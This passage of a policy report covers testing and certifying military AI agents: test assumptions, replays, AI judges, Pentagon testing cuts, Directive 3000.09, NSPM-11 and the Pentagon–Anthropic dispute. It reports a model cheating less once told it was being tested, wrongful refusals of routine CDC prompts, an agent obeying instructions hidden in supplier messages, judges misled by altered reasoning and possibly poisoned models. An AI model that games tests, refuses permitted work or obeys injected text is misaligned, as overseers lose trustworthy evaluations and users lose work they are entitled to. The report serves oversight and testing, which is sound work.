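The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department plans to add them when test procedures mature. The guidebook is advisory and leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. A staff agent built on a language model, such as the network agent, therefore falls outside both documents, though more general rules on operational testing still apply to it. Another guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for early tests of calibrated trust and emergent behaviour, which arises only when parts interact.

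The manual appears to be still in force, though the evidence is indirect and concerns its parent instruction, 5000.98. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to at least April 2026, lists 5000.98, and a recent Department of Defense instruction still directs testers to follow it.

### Eight assumptions about the thing being tested

Richard and colleagues investigated whether established test methods suit agents. They extracted 240 practices from 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then identified each method's assumptions, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement,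 AI evaluation and policy.

| Assumption | How an agent strains it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent combines its tools into new sequences of actions |
| Testers can list the inputs in advance | The agent chooses sources as it works |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools and helper agents join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
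| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send one another inputs that no tester wrote |
| An operator can step in to prevent harm | The agent may act faster than one person can follow |

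The problem with classes of behaviour is clearest in one of their military scenarios. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. Both count as reassigning one unit, so a tester who samples one case from that class may check the harmless move and never see the dangerous one. Finer classes would help only if the tester had already thought of the difference that matters.

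An agent that chooses its own sources can also make test results hard to compare. Suppose testers run a ship-tracking agent in clear weather and in fog, and in fog it relies more on underwater microphones. If its accuracy falls, the cause may be the fog or the change of source. Testers need many repeated runs, and a record of every source the agent used, to separate the two.

Goal drift may be the hardest case, because a useful agent is supposed to change its priorities. Suppose a coordination agent moves reconnaissance drones from the northern sector to the southern one. It may have understood new intelligence correctly or misread the commander's intent, and the order looks the same either way. Lower commands then adjust their plans to match. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of goal drift but no standard one.

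The researchers ran no experiments, so the 240 practices show how widely they searched, not how often any method fails on an agent. Classified programmes, informal practice or work outside the US, UK and NATO may already solve some of these problems. The researchers drew their interviewees from their own contacts, who may share their concerns. Still, the Pentagon left generative AI out of its manual because the procedures were not mature, which supports the main conclusion.

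### Replays and frozen copies

Richard and colleagues suggest ways to recover some of the lost evidence, though nobody has validated most of them in military command. One is to record every model response, tool result and document in a run, so that testers can repeat the run with the recordings instead of live systems and change one thing at a time. For example, if the network agent ignores a suspicious transfer, testers can delete the note describing such transfers as routine backups and see whether the agent investigates. Replays are limited because the agent may then query a different log for which there is no recording.

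To detect change in service, testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the fielded agent's work. They first need to know how often two identical copies disagree. If the rate is 8%, a sample of 200 cases will produce 16 disagreements on average. If the fielded agent and the frozen copy disagree on 20, chance could easily explain it, but 40 would be strong evidence that the fielded agent has changed. Someone must still find out which is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful.

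### Grading when many plans are acceptable

Testers need a standard, which software engineers call an oracle, for telling right behaviour from wrong. When an agent classifies images, the oracle is each image's label, but a planning problem rarely has a single right answer. The network agent could respond to data theft by blocking the outside address, isolating the computer, or leaving the connection open while officers trace the thief, and experts might accept any of the three.

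Final-outcome grading checks only the result, such as whether the theft has stopped and supply requests still get through. It takes little effort and lets the agent choose its own method. But it passes an agent that deleted an audit log along the way or stopped the theft by a lucky guess.

Step-by-step grading catches these failures by checking which tools the agent used, with what settings and in what order. It takes more labour than checking outcomes. If an expert spends one minute on each of 40 steps, grading 300 runs takes 200 hours, compared with 25 hours for five-minute checks of the outcomes. An expert who expects one approach may also mark down a good alternative. Testers can save work by writing rules such as "check live traffic before blocking an internal server" and having a program apply them to every log. These rules work however the agent words its reasoning, but they catch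 only mistakes that somebody anticipated.

An AI judge is a language model that reads the trajectory and applies written criteria. Richard and colleagues cite research in which judges that gathered their own evidence were nearly as reliable as human graders on software tasks. But in the first benchmark to compare trajectory judges against expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. Verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning.

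An enemy who can alter an agent's written reasoning can also mislead a judge. Richard and colleagues do not specify whether the reported rise of up to 90% in false positives is relative or in percentage points. If a judge wrongly accepted 10% of bad runs before, a 90% relative rise would bring that to 19%, while a rise of 90 percentage points would bring it to 100%.

Even without manipulation, an AI judge's verdicts can give a misleading failure rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are unacceptable, and the judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the acceptable ones. It flags 40 unacceptable runs and 95 acceptable ones. Experts then have to read 135 runs instead of 1,000, but they miss ten unacceptable ones. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 13.5% instead of 5%. Richard and colleagues likewise consider AI judges better for exploring and sorting runs than for certifying an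 agent.

### Time and money

Testing accounted for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites. It may account for a larger share for agents because their models change every few months. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on military AI, requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within about a month. If the network agent needs 299 trials, each a six-hour investigation, the runs alone take 75 days on one test network, or 25 days on three.

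An older programme, the MQ-8C Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter, shows how long testing can last. The Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract for it in 2012, and it first flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019. The six years between first flight and clearance included continued development, so they do not measure the delay from testing alone. The long assessment did not guarantee reliable service, as accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020. In 2024 the Navy decided to give the helicopter up.

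THAAD, a missile-defence system, went under contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995. Years of failures followed, which its manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The Army received its first system in 2008, and tests after software upgrades were still failing as late as 2020. The tests found real defects, and skipping the tests would have delivered an unreliable system sooner. The later failures show that an upgrade can damage a system that has been in service for years, which is also a risk for AI agents.

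Ukraine has cut the approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach is reasonable for a cheap drone whose pilot can see it fail and has another one ready, but it is much riskier for a staff agent, because its faulty reports may look like good ones.

### The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

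Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle. The office oversees tests of major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff.

Reports differ on the size of the cut because they start from different totals. Steckler puts it at nearly 74% of the staff and 80% of the budget, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at roughly half the staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the cut, so a limit of 45 would be about half. Government auditors counted authorised civilian posts, which fell 76%, from 126 to 30. Members of Congress quoted that count in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The order also ended the office's contractor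 support.

Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cut would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) presents the reorganisation as a chance to reduce bureaucratic friction and focus on the office's legal duties. The old system did need reform. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 13 recommendations for test policy, including earlier involvement of testers and more repeated testing during development. The Pentagon fully accepted seven. But involving testers earlier requires staff, so the GAO's findings are a weak argument for cutting them.

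The office's last two directors objected in War on the Rocks (2025) that the cuts risked giving troops "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". They wanted to modernise testing with new tools while keeping experienced staff. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*) that those who remained would "unquestionably fail at their mission". All three had led or advised the office, so they know its work and have a reason to defend it.

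A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The lawmakers' letter gives more detail from the audit. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, yet the workload still grew. The cut took the office from one authorised civilian post for about every two programmes to one for nearly every six. Staff took on programmes in unfamiliar fields, and for about two months they lacked access to a contractor-managed central store of test data. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route.

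The office was also due to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing, but had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. By the end of July, the lawmakers wrote, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website.

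GAO's audit is good evidence of lost capacity, but it does not identify a weapon that failed in service because of the cuts. Such a failure could take years to appear. GAO warns of "undocumented shortfalls", faults that reach troops without a tester having recorded them, so a lack of reported failures would be poor evidence that the smaller office is coping.

### A test range for AI

NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range. Kane and Chaudhry write that it also orders standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, but provides no money for the work. Congress had separately authorised a testing sandbox, a governance subcommittee and an evaluation team drawn from several offices, but by August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. In the meantime, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the vendors whose products it is judging.

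A useful test range for the network agent would copy an army network, with realistic traffic, human attackers and officers who have other alerts to read. The tasks would have to stay secret from suppliers, like the hidden images in the drone's component tests. The range would also have to be hard to recognise as a test, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in one environment after a tester told it that it was in a benchmark. Dull traffic and out-of-date inventory entries may therefore matter as much as clever attacks. The range would also need strong isolation. Richard and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes that involved cyber capabilities.

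Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent test centres in universities and federally funded research centres. The test centres would compare AI with human analysts on classified data, repeat attacks on each new model version, and measure how carefully operators check recommendations when working at a wartime pace. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already evaluate classified systems and could start this work.

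## Certification and the decision to field

Before an agent enters service, somebody with authority must accept its test results. Several authorities share this job, each covering one kind of risk, and none certifies an agent as "trustworthy AI". An armed drone on a US military network, for example, could need four approvals.

| Approval | Main question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Can it fly without endangering other aircraft or people below? | The service's airworthiness authority |
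| Cybersecurity authorisation | Is the risk of connecting it to the network acceptable? | An official who accepts that risk |
| Legal review | Would its intended use break the law of war? | Military lawyers |
| Senior policy review | Can commanders exercise enough judgment over its use of force? | Three senior Pentagon officials |

For a ship or a ground vehicle, a platform safety approval replaces airworthiness. Even all four approvals together do not establish that the AI works well. A drone may fly safely, resist intruders and comply with the law but miss one truck in three, and the official in charge of the purchase may still decide that it is worth having.

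The network agent may need only one of the four approvals, the cybersecurity authorisation, because it does not fly and does not count as a weapon under the Pentagon's rules. That authorisation covers whether an intruder could get in through the agent, but none of the four covers whether the agent blocks the right server.

### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before fielding.

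In a legal review, lawyers assess the weapon and its intended use, for example whether troops can aim it at soldiers without also hitting civilians. A favourable review does not make every later attack lawful, so commanders still have to judge each one. Learning makes the lawyers' job harder because the weapon can change after they approve it. For example, engineers might retrain an approved tank-recognising drone to find more tanks under camouflage. If the new version also attacks bulldozers, the old review no longer describes the weapon. US policy also requires a legal review of modifications, but this helps only if somebody recognises the retraining as a modification.

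### Directive 3000.09

The senior policy review comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued publicly in January 2023. The directive defines autonomous weapon systems and two related categories. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than enemy tanks in general.

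Tan shows how hard that line can be to apply. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

All these weapons must pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Changes made after the initial operational tests require further tests to show that critical safety features still work. The directive requires AI testing but does not give detailed procedures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described this as a lack of specific testing protocols for AI. The directive also contains no pass mark. The aim is to reduce unintended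 engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need approval at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the weapon will stay within limits of time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan exists. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials check that the programme has test evidence, trained operators, understandable controls and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

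The table applies these rules to systems from earlier sections and two invented drones.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mile drone whose pilot picks the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship from missiles, under supervision | Exempt local defence | No |
| Drone that attacks any tank it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
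| Drone that only jams enemy radars it finds | Exempt, as non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Cyber agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE | Outside the directive | No |

A weapon's category can depend on both what it can do and how troops use it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Tan cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still decides whether to attack. Under the directive, commanders need approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it out of the exempt categories. A unit that has lost its radio links in combat would have a strong reason to break this rule.

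The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for notice to Congress within 30 days, including the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The notice would let Congress ask questions but would not block the weapon.

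### Planning agents and the sensor-to-strike chain

Agent Network, the Pentagon project that turns intelligence into options for commanders, does not require senior review however the Pentagon classifies it. If it is decision-support software, the directive does not apply, because it covers only weapons. If it is part of a weapon, that weapon is semi-autonomous as long as a person selects each target, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. The directive allows these weapons to automate pointing out targets to operators and ranking selected targets. An agent could therefore reduce 400 possible targets to three, and the rules would treat the commander who chose among the three as having selected the target.

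Tan finds it unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps belong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to settle this by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software that directs the force. CSIS argues that the present definition already depends on what a system does, but that officials still read it as describing drones and missiles. Software that assigns targets to a hundred drones makes the lethal decision, so reviewing each drone would miss that decision.

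The new wording may change little. Software that selects and attacks targets on its own arguably meets the 2023 definition already, and Agent Network would fall outside both definitions because a commander makes the choice. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. Tan also opposes a wholesale rewrite and wants clearer definitions with examples of current systems.

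CSIS also describes the proposal more broadly, as covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a supply agent that sends shells to a gun battery, and three senior officials could not review every such program. Networks also change constantly. One that connected 40 types of drone, each updated every two months, would receive 240 updates a year, any of which might alter how the whole network behaves. A more workable rule might require tests for all software that ranks or recommends targets, and reserve senior review for software that can order an attack.

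Neither proposal would bring in cyber agents unless the Pentagon also removed their separate exclusion.

### The update due in September

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the revision "the pivotal near-term deliverable" for autonomy. No updated text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The White House separately ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within the same 90 days.

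Critics had worried about what a quick revision of the directive would remove. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published a letter warning that shorter testing or weaker human judgment could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in allied countries, which might then deny American forces the use of bases and airspace. The office's announcement linked the update to the memorandum's phrase about eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but that phrase comes from the general policy on adoption. The order to update the directive refers to "deliberate adoption" and respect for the chain of command, although it also requires consistency with the general policy. Horowitz was less concerned, trusting the armed forces to insist on weapons that work.

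The 2023 text of the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander may exercise before launch. It also sets out how officials can approve a weapon that attacks without further input after launch. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text does not require this.

For staff agents, other parts of NSPM-11 may matter more than the directive, because they cover all AI in national security work. The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to send two White House officials standard methods for testing AI. The methods were to include ways to verify that a system conforms and to keep high-security systems dependable over time. The officials review them before publication "where appropriate", so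 some may stay secret. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due a month before the methods.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this with the Biden administration's approach, under which developers volunteered their models for testing by NIST, the civilian standards institute. Testing inside the security agencies can use classified tasks that no supplier has seen. But if the methods also stay classified, outside experts cannot tell whether the pass marks are strict.

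### Congress's proposals

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a fuller set of rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would write the directive's review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. Systems would need a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be especially useful, since they are more common than disasters and reveal some of the same faults.

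The committee also wanted weapons that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces this requirement to Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to retain authority over lethal force. NOTUS noted that the bill does not define human judgment. The bill lists the controls a system must have, but a commander with a working stop button may still have only a few seconds to decide whether to press it.

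The bill would leave much of the judging of realistic tests to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, even though the administration has asked to cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee's version directed the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for selected programmes, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and the availability of the annual reports that DOT&E took offline. These provisions bind the Pentagon only once the bill becomes law.

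### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence takes a broader approach in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, which covers AI across defence, including staff agents that are not weapons. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how its teams apply the rules. Teams assess each project's ethical risks, and the most serious cases can go to ministers. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its weapons also need an Article 36 review.

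NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and aimed to finish it that year. The board wanted to turn the alliance's principles for responsible use, such as lawfulness, traceability and reliability, into checks that companies and institutions could apply. In its 2024 AI strategy, NATO still treated an alliance-wide testing system as a goal.

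| Framework | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The service that wants the weapon | Human judgment, realistic tests, legality | Three senior officials, twice |
| UK JSP 936 | The team responsible for the AI | That it has assessed and managed the risks over the system's life | Its organisation's responsible officer, and ministers in the gravest cases |
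| NATO's planned standard | A developer or institution | That a project follows the alliance's principles | An assessor, whose findings each member could accept or reject |

The American review is narrow, but it requires three officials to approve each weapon. The British rules cover many more systems, so people closer to the projects make most of the decisions, and they may also be under pressure to deliver those projects. A NATO certificate could spare a supplier from proving the same thing to 32 governments. But NATO cannot license its members' weapons, and a country that requires an officer to review each target would still have to decide whether an ally's agent met that rule.

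### An assurance case for a logistics agent

In a hypothetical example, an army wants an agent to order truck parts for one brigade's depot without a clerk's approval. The agent is not a weapon, so senior Pentagon officials do not have to review it, but an assurance case can still show why the depot should rely on it.

**Claim.** For the next six months, when the agent orders catalogue parts costing up to $5,000 for this depot in peacetime, it will make a harmful error in fewer than one order in 200. An error is harmful if it keeps a truck out of service for at least two extra days.

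Testers had the agent repeat 600 past orders from separate repair jobs, and it made no harmful errors. Supporting a claim of 99.5% reliability at 95% confidence requires 598 trials without a failure. The agent then proposed 100 live orders over a month, while clerks placed them. The clerks changed three, none of which would have delayed a truck as proposed. Finally, testers hid instructions in 100 supplier messages. The agent attempted two orders outside the catalogue, and a separate checker blocked both.

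**Argument.** The past orders support the error rate, and the live month suggests that they resemble current work. The checker limits the harm from any one mistake without relying on the agent's judgment. However, the agent obeyed two of the hidden instructions, and the checker would not have stopped an order for the wrong part if that part was in the catalogue. Clerks must therefore keep approving any order that follows a supplier's message.

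The approval expires after six months because the agent's memory may have changed its behaviour by then. It ends sooner if engineers change the model, instructions or tools, or if the brigade deploys. Three harmful errors in a month suspend it. With 100 orders a month and a true harmful-error rate of one in 200, three or more would occur by chance in about 1.4% of months.

The remaining risk is that, even if the claim is true, the depot might have up to about three harmful errors in 600 orders. The commander of the support battalion accepts this risk by name. The approval lapses when a new commander takes over unless they sign it too, so responsibility for the risk never stays with someone who has left.

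The case is short because the claim is narrow. Almost none of this evidence would apply if the army wanted the agent to order ammunition in combat.

### Why approvals should lapse

The senior approval in Directive 3000.09 has no expiry date. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", and a series of small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose engineers retrain a weapon every week and each update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. After 26 weeks, the chance of at least one such fault is about 41%, even though no single update looked substantial. If the approval had a fixed end date, somebody would have to test the weapon with all its updates.

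Civil aviation is one possible model. In the European Union, most aircraft need design approval and an airworthiness review certificate that lasts one year. Makers must classify each design change as minor or major, and major changes get closer scrutiny. If a fault appears in service, the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet. This works well for wear and known defects, but an agent that learns to behave badly in its second week could continue for most of a year before its next review.

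Medical regulators have dealt more directly with software that changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer file a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test each one. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one. The European Union also limits certificates for medical devices to five years.

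An army could write such a plan for the network agent. The plan might let engineers retrain the agent on newly found malware at any time, provided that its tools and network stayed the same and each version passed 299 hidden test cases without a failure. Giving the agent permission to change routing tables would require a new approval. The hidden cases would also have to change over time, because engineers would otherwise gradually learn the test's contents from the failures.

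Most good updates would fail a test that requires 299 cases without a failure. A version that is truly 99.5% reliable is better than the 99% the test is meant to show, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. Testers could allow a few failures in a longer series, but an adversary may not give them the extra time.

The main objection to renewing certification is that it delays fixes. Suppose a unit flies 20 attack drones a day and a new Russian jammer cuts their success rate from 70% to 30%. If engineers have a fix that would restore the old rate, each day of waiting means eight fewer successful strikes, and a two-week review means 112 fewer. A commander would reasonably ask whether the review could prevent enough harm to justify losing those strikes, and for a cheap drone whose pilot still picks the target, it often could not.

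A temporary approval can reduce the harm caused by waiting for full tests. After a day of tests, the unit could fly the new version for 14 days in one sector, with the pilot still choosing every target. Full tests would run meanwhile, and the old version would stay ready on each drone's computer. A temporary approval suits the network agent only if its actions are easy to reverse. After an urgent update, the approval could let the agent block outside addresses for an hour at a time, but keep internal servers under the watch officer's control until the tests are complete. Commanders may be tempted to renew temporary approvals without reading the test results, so each approval should end automatically after 14 days unless the owner of the risk signs again.

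## Dependence on the company that supplies the model

An army can lose a working agent even if it signs every contract renewal on time, because another company trained the model inside it. That company may replace the model, restrict its use, withdraw it or refuse to support it. If the supplier replaces the network agent's model overnight, the watch officer has a different agent the next morning, even if its tools, memory and instructions have not changed since testing.

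How much control a supplier keeps over a model depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the agent exchanges text over a network with computers that the supplier or a cloud company controls. The supplier can switch off the model or change it between two calls. With delivered weights, the customer or its contractor holds a copy of the model itself, which is billions of numbers produced by training. If that copy is on a closed military network, the supplier cannot switch it off or change it.

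### Where a supplier can intervene

| Point of control | What may change | What the watch officer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The supplier or cloud company cuts the service | The agent stops in the middle of an investigation |
| Version | A new model replaces the one that testers approved | Familiar cases get different verdicts |
| Use policy | The supplier forbids a task that it used to allow | Perhaps nothing, until a contractor or lawyer stops the task |
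| Trained refusals | A new version declines requests that the old one carried out | The agent will not analyse a piece of malware |
| Contract terms | One side ends the agreement or adds a condition | Nothing until the removal date, when the agent disappears |

A contract can specify a fixed version of the model, which keeps the test results valid for longer. But that version falls behind newer models, and a supplier that hosts it may eventually want the computers for something else.

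Use policies and trained refusals are easy to confuse because both limit what a customer can do. The use policy for Claude Gov, the models that Anthropic builds for national security users, was purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

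A model's tendency to refuse some requests is part of its weights, so a delivered copy will have it too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Even rare refusals can disrupt an agent's work. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of steps, and the refusals are independent, 39% of fifty-step investigations will include at least one wrongful refusal.

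### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil portal and told Anthropic to replace its use restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were already in its terms when the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

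Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, who would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such a clause, the supplier sets no limits beyond those in the law.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Claude.

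The customer caused the interruption. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, while Anthropic, the supplier, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's ruling.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
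|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | A 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term led to the exclusion, not its views |
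| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge, Rita Lin, on the narrower law. The majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter under the broader law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive acts, which would not include a company's open enforcement of its terms. The government had already conceded in California that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

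On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the government, which is a small number to base a prediction on. Meanwhile the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

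### Two arguments about reliability

Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In a later declaration, Michael said that Anthropic wanted officials to call it in real time for any exception to its limits. If so, a commander planning an operation could not have relied on getting permission.

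Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it could not access, alter or switch off a deployed copy of its model, so the evidence did not support the fear of a remote shutdown. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver future versions already "poisoned". The appeals majority relied on a milder point, that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and so needs new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training.

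The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, but tests can miss a hidden behaviour. If the behaviour appears on one input in 10,000, 299 ordinary trials have a 97% chance of missing it. Testing therefore protects an army better against a careless supplier than against a dishonest one.

This argument is weak because it applies to every supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so its case rested only on its distrust of Anthropic. The government's conduct also suggested it did not expect sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

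Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's model, Claude, could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Two of its other objections would apply even if Claude never made a mistake: it argued that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance, and that giving up its limits would contradict its values.

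Both sides relied on the model's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". Katsas saw this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, which saw the same problem as a reason to keep the model out of weapons.

An "any lawful use" clause determines who decides whether Claude is good enough for a weapon, but not whether it is. With the clause, the Pentagon judges from its own tests. Without it, the supplier can rule out a use before the Pentagon tests it. The supplier knows more about how its model fails, and the armed forces know more about the conditions in which they would use it. A limit based on reliability could specify the test the model must pass for the limit to be lifted, so that the two sides could argue about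 test results.

### The rule against disabling and altering

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, makes the Pentagon's concern a general rule. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

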